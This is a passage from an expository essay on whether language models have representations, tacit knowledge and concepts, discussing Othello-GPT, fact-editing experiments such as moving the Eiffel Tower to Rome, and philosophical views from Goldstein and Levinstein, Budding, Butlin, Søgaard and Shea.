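Maha's rule also shows a weakness in arguing by elimination. A shortcut can handle new cases without representing what they are about, so a system that isn't a look-up table may still lack the relevant representation. Besides representing the board, Othello-GPT seems to use many such shortcuts, including a rule that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are full. The colour test makes representation plausible, but only experiments on a model's internal states can establish it.

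### Five conditions on representation

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein make a broader case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They don't choose between theories of representation, but take a condition from each of the main ones and argue that language models satisfy them all:

- *Information*: the state carries information about the world.
- *Causation*: the state affects what the system does.
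- *Reasoning*: the system uses the state in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
- *Structure*: relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
- *Selection*: a process such as evolution or training gave the state its role.

Probes provide evidence of information, interventions of causation, and the colour test of structure. For selection, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to evolution, because training keeps the weights that reduce errors much as natural selection keeps the traits that help animals survive. They doubt it matters that mutations are random and changes to weights aren't.

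Their evidence about reasoning includes a study of the concept MOP. In one story, Jane attaches a bundle of cloth to a long stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses the object on another spill. Researchers varied Jane's purpose, the object's physical form and John's actions, then asked GPT-4 how appropriate it was to call the object a mop. As with people, the object's form and John's actions affected the answer more than Jane's purpose did. This suggests that GPT-4 has some grasp of how an object's purpose, form and use are connected. But the researchers looked only at its answers, and they did not go as far as concluding that it builds a causal model of mops.

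None of the five conditions directly tests whether a state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026) propose such a test in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Suppose a model completes "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A researcher can use a probe to see whether the model's state encodes a plural subject and, if so, shift the state towards the singular. If the model then writes "is", the original error probably came from misrepresenting the subject as plural. The test assumes that the state is supposed to represent the subject's number, and justifying that assumption still requires a theory of what the state is for.

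Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge counterevidence. A model that learns in training that Rex is the mayor's dog may be unable to say who the mayor's dog is, a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. This seems to violate Evans's generality constraint, since the model can apparently think of Rex as the mayor's dog but can't identify the mayor's dog as Rex. However, models can usually reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the problem may be more with how they retrieve stored facts than with how they combine concepts.

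Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in cases like this the representations may be present but very complex and sensitive to context. This reply is hard to test, because almost any failure could be a sign of a complicated representation. Their claim that the conditions come in degrees is more convincing. A robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them slightly, and a language model meets them much more fully. But a representation can meet them very well without being a concept, as the visual system's record of retinal disparity probably does.

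### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding argues that language models can have more than isolated representations, because they can meet Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge. Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could meet them. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so inputs about coffee share no single property. Davies thought that without one, nothing ensures that the same component processes them all.

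Budding replies that the inputs only need to be similar. Language models turn words into vectors, and words with related meanings get vectors that lie close together. If nearby vectors lead to similar processing, one component can handle all the inputs about coffee even though they aren't identical. Her argument is then:

1. The words that a language model receives and produces stand for things.
2. Inputs with similar meanings produce similar vectors, which lead the model to process them in similar ways.
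3. In at least some models, a single component helps to produce all the answers that depend on a given fact.
4. So at least some models have tacit knowledge of facts.

Her evidence for the third premise comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who wanted to find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring certain middle layers had the most effect, at the point where the model processes the last word of the tower's name.

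The team then edited the weights of one such layer so that the model would put the tower in Rome. Let k be the vector, scaled to length 1, that the tower's name sends into the layer, and let W be the layer's weights. The layer's usual output for the tower is Wk, and v* is an output that leads to "Rome". In simplified form, the edit changes the layer's output for any input x from Wx to

Wx + (k·x)(v* − Wk).

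For the tower itself, k·x is 1 and the output becomes v*. For an input at right angles to k, the product is 0 and nothing changes. An input that overlaps with k by 0.3 gets 30% of the change, so an edit can spill over onto similar landmarks. (The team's actual method includes a correction that reduces this.)

After such edits, models usually gave the new answer to reworded questions as well as to the original one, and most answers about other subjects stayed the same. Budding also reports that an edited model described the sights a visitor would pass on the way as if the tower had moved. One would expect this if a single component supplied the tower's location, but not if the model stored each sentence about the tower separately.

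The formula gives a reason for caution, though, because a reworded question still contains the tower's name and so sends something close to k into the layer. The edit would then produce "Rome" even if the model had originally stored the location somewhere else. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits to other layers often worked about as well as edits to the layer where the fact seemed to be stored. So even if changing a component changes all the answers about the tower, this does not show that the component produced the original answers. Budding accepts that the method may not reliably locate a common cause, and suggests that the cause may be spread over several layers.

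In 2023, other teams led by Roi Cohen and Zexuan Zhong tested whether thousands of edits carried over to connected facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also answer that the tower is in Italy and that a visitor there should expect to hear Italian. The edited models usually recalled the new fact, but they often failed to change the answers that followed from it. Cohen's team got better results by stating the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the model.

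These failures are compatible with a model having tacit knowledge. Davies's conditions require only that one family of answers, such as those that give the tower's location, have a common cause. They don't require the model to infer anything further from those answers. But the failures count against treating the edited association as a belief, because a belief that the tower is in Rome ought to combine with a belief that Rome is in Italy. The better results from prompting suggest that the model can make this inference, and that the edit doesn't put the new fact where the model can use it in reasoning. When researchers instead swapped "France" for "China" in a model's J-space, its answers about the capital, language and continent all changed together. This is stronger evidence of a common cause than the Eiffel Tower edit, although it concerns what the model is representing at the time and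 not what it has stored.

Budding doesn't claim that tacit knowledge requires concepts. Knowing in the ordinary sense that Paris is the capital of France would require some concept of France and of a capital, but Budding sets aside whether models have this kind of knowledge.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz go further and attribute a kind of conceptual understanding to language models. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it according to what a model connects.

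At the conceptual tier, a model connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers found one feature that responded to words for eyes in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. Such a feature counts as a representation of eyes only if it responds specifically to eyes and not to faces in general, and if the model uses it and can misapply it. Beckmann and Queloz, like Harding, look to training to determine what counts as misapplying it. The model's grasp of the concept deepens when it links the feature to others that help define the concept, as CAT is linked to MAMMAL.

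The next tier concerns facts that could have been otherwise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in San Francisco. A model may store these facts or track them as they change, as Othello-GPT tracks the board.

At the highest tier, which they call principled understanding, a model finds a rule that connects many facts. Their main example is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 112 is followed by 0. On this loop 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorised the sums it saw and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to answer new sums almost perfectly. Researchers found that it treated numbers as rotations of a circle and added two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other.

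A model may reach a high tier on one task and rely on memory or shortcuts on another. It may also do both at once, because language models run many mechanisms in parallel. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by promoting sports in general, and another responds to the name by promoting basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

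Less accurate mechanisms in a network sometimes override more accurate ones. In one language model, researchers found a circuit that correctly tracked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how believable the statements were.

This makes it difficult to say whether the model has the concept VALID. Part of it treats valid arguments correctly, but the model as a whole often doesn't. People are also more willing to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, and nobody infers from this that they lack the concept. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice that a shortcut is misleading them and override it, whereas language models seem to have no central control that would let them do this. They conclude that a model's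 good answers are not enough reason to trust it to keep using its best mechanism. The point also applies to concepts, because the features they describe belong to parts of a model, and it takes a further argument to show that what a part represents is something the model thinks.

### What the system is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin offered a different reason for doubt in 2021. He compared GPT-3, which developers had trained only to continue text, with an imagined chatbot that diagnoses illness:

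1. What a system's states represent depends on what the system is for.
2. A text predictor is for continuing text, and it needs only information about words to do that.
3. A diagnostic chatbot is for finding out what is wrong with patients, so it needs information about things like skin and rashes.
4. So the chatbot's states can represent rashes, while the text predictor's can represent only the word "rash".

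GPT-3 might correctly answer that Richard I was king of England before John. Butlin thought this would show only that the model had information about which sentences are common, and he expected it to repeat common mistakes as readily as truths.

To have the concept RASH, the chatbot would have to represent rashes and also satisfy Evans's generality constraint, preferably in Camp's demanding sense, which requires thought that isn't prompted by the surroundings. Butlin expected a good diagnostic system to do so, since it might hear about a rash, consider shingles and ask questions to test the idea. Although the chatbot would never have had a rash or a headache, it could borrow the concepts from people who use the words, much as Burge's patient borrows ARTHRITIS from doctors.

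Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that Butlin's distinction has absurd results. Suppose developers train a text predictor further to turn it into a chatbot, but the predictor is already so good that its weights don't change. The models before and after training would be identical, but only one could refer to rashes. Developers copy and back up models all the time, so whether a particular copy understood anything would depend on its history.

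This objection is less decisive than it looks. Two banknotes can be physically identical although one is counterfeit, and anyone who ties what a state represents to its history will expect that physically identical models can likewise differ in what they represent. The second premise is easier to challenge. A system may need information about the world to predict text, just as a person finishing other people's sentences about rashes will do better if they know something about rashes. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding, from the fact that developers trained a model to predict words, that it does nothing else.

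Even if Butlin is right about pure text predictors, his argument applies to few of the systems people use now. Developers usually train an assistant further, on human judgements of which answers are helpful and honest. As Millière and Buckner report, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. By Butlin's principle, such an assistant is more like the diagnostic chatbot than like GPT-3.

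Søgaard also argues that models trained only on text can refer to things. Researchers have matched the words of two languages without a dictionary by lining up the patterns of similarity among the words' vectors. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only grammar and which sentences follow from which. But the success might show only that speakers of both languages use their words in similar patterns. Matching "dog" with the German "Hund" doesn't connect either word to dogs. Søgaard partly allows for this by calling what the matching supports "weak" reference, which relates words to other representations of the world and not to the world itself.

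### Which features of human thought matter

Shea, who allows both broad and narrow definitions of "concept", applies this view to language models in a reply to the philosopher Sarah Fisher. Shea agrees that the models lack much of what people use when they think with concepts. For example, someone who wonders whether a Great Dane would fit in a small car can picture the dog on the back seat by combining their concepts with systems that specialise in vision, space and movement. A model trained only on text seems to lack most of these systems, though Shea leaves open whether learning how colours relate to each other might give it a simple version of one.

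For Shea, this is an important difference between people and current chatbots, but it needn't mean that chatbots lack concepts. Shea starts with examples, the elements that people can freely recombine when they deliberate, and tries to find out what those elements are like. Even free recombination could turn out not to be one of their real properties. This approach rules out a single answer about whether machines have concepts, which a critic might say makes the question unanswerable, but it still allows a separate answer for each definition.

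The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that machines may reveal requirements for having concepts that nobody had noticed. Current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of children, animals, people with brain injuries or any other natural mind. Features that natural minds share and models lack may turn out to be part of what people mean by "concept". Comparing models with natural minds is a useful way to look for such features, but an unusual pattern of mistakes doesn't show that a model lacks concepts. To show that, one would have to identify what is missing and explain why concepts require it.

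### Defining a concept and misapplying it

It is unusual to define a concept correctly and then misapply it. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They argued that a few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme clearly, for example, can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct explanation is much weaker evidence that they understand the concept.

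In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to fill a gap in a poem with this scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they often failed to tell examples of it from other things, with an average error score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. Some models often rejected examples they had produced.

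People can also describe things they can't do. Kant's doctor, for example, knows the rules about a disease but doesn't recognise it in a patient. In Piccinini's terms, the models may have had something like the explicit concept without a matching implicit one, which would make them the reverse of the person sorting photographs. Anyone who thinks that possessing a concept includes being able to apply it would then have a reason not to treat a good definition as proof of a concept.

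However, some of the mistakes may have had other causes. Language models process text in chunks that don't correspond neatly to sounds, so a model might understand what rhyme is but have poor information about which words rhyme. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that poor performance doesn't always mean an ability is missing. The results also come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the far more capable models of late 2026 make the same mistake.

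### Where reflective access comes in

None of these positions makes reflective access a requirement for everything that might count as a concept.

| Position | What it attributes to networks | Role of reflective access |
|---|---|---|
| Yetman | Representations, which may or may not be concepts | Irrelevant to representation |
| *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* | Representations that meet five conditions to some degree | Irrelevant; none of the conditions mentions it |
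| Budding | Tacit knowledge | Irrelevant |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Conceptual understanding, mixed with shortcuts | Irrelevant to the conceptual tier, but relevant to trust |
| Butlin | Concepts, in chatbots with the right function | Irrelevant |
| Søgaard | Meaning and reference | Irrelevant |
| Shea | Depends on the definition of "concept" | Necessary on a broad definition, unnecessary on a narrow one, and perhaps a matter of degree |

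Budding calls a rule tacit when an observer can't read it directly from the system and has to interpret what the system's components do. A rule can be tacit in this sense whether or not the system itself has access to it, so a model could report a rule that it knows tacitly.

The philosophers in the table nearly agree partly because most of them take their conditions from theories of representation, which deal largely with subpersonal states that no one expects a thinker to notice. Someone who follows Ginsborg could accept all the experimental results and still ask whether a model takes its answers to fit. GPT-4o's judgment that its own word didn't rhyme is the right kind of evidence, but a model could reach that judgment by checking the line as it would check anyone else's.
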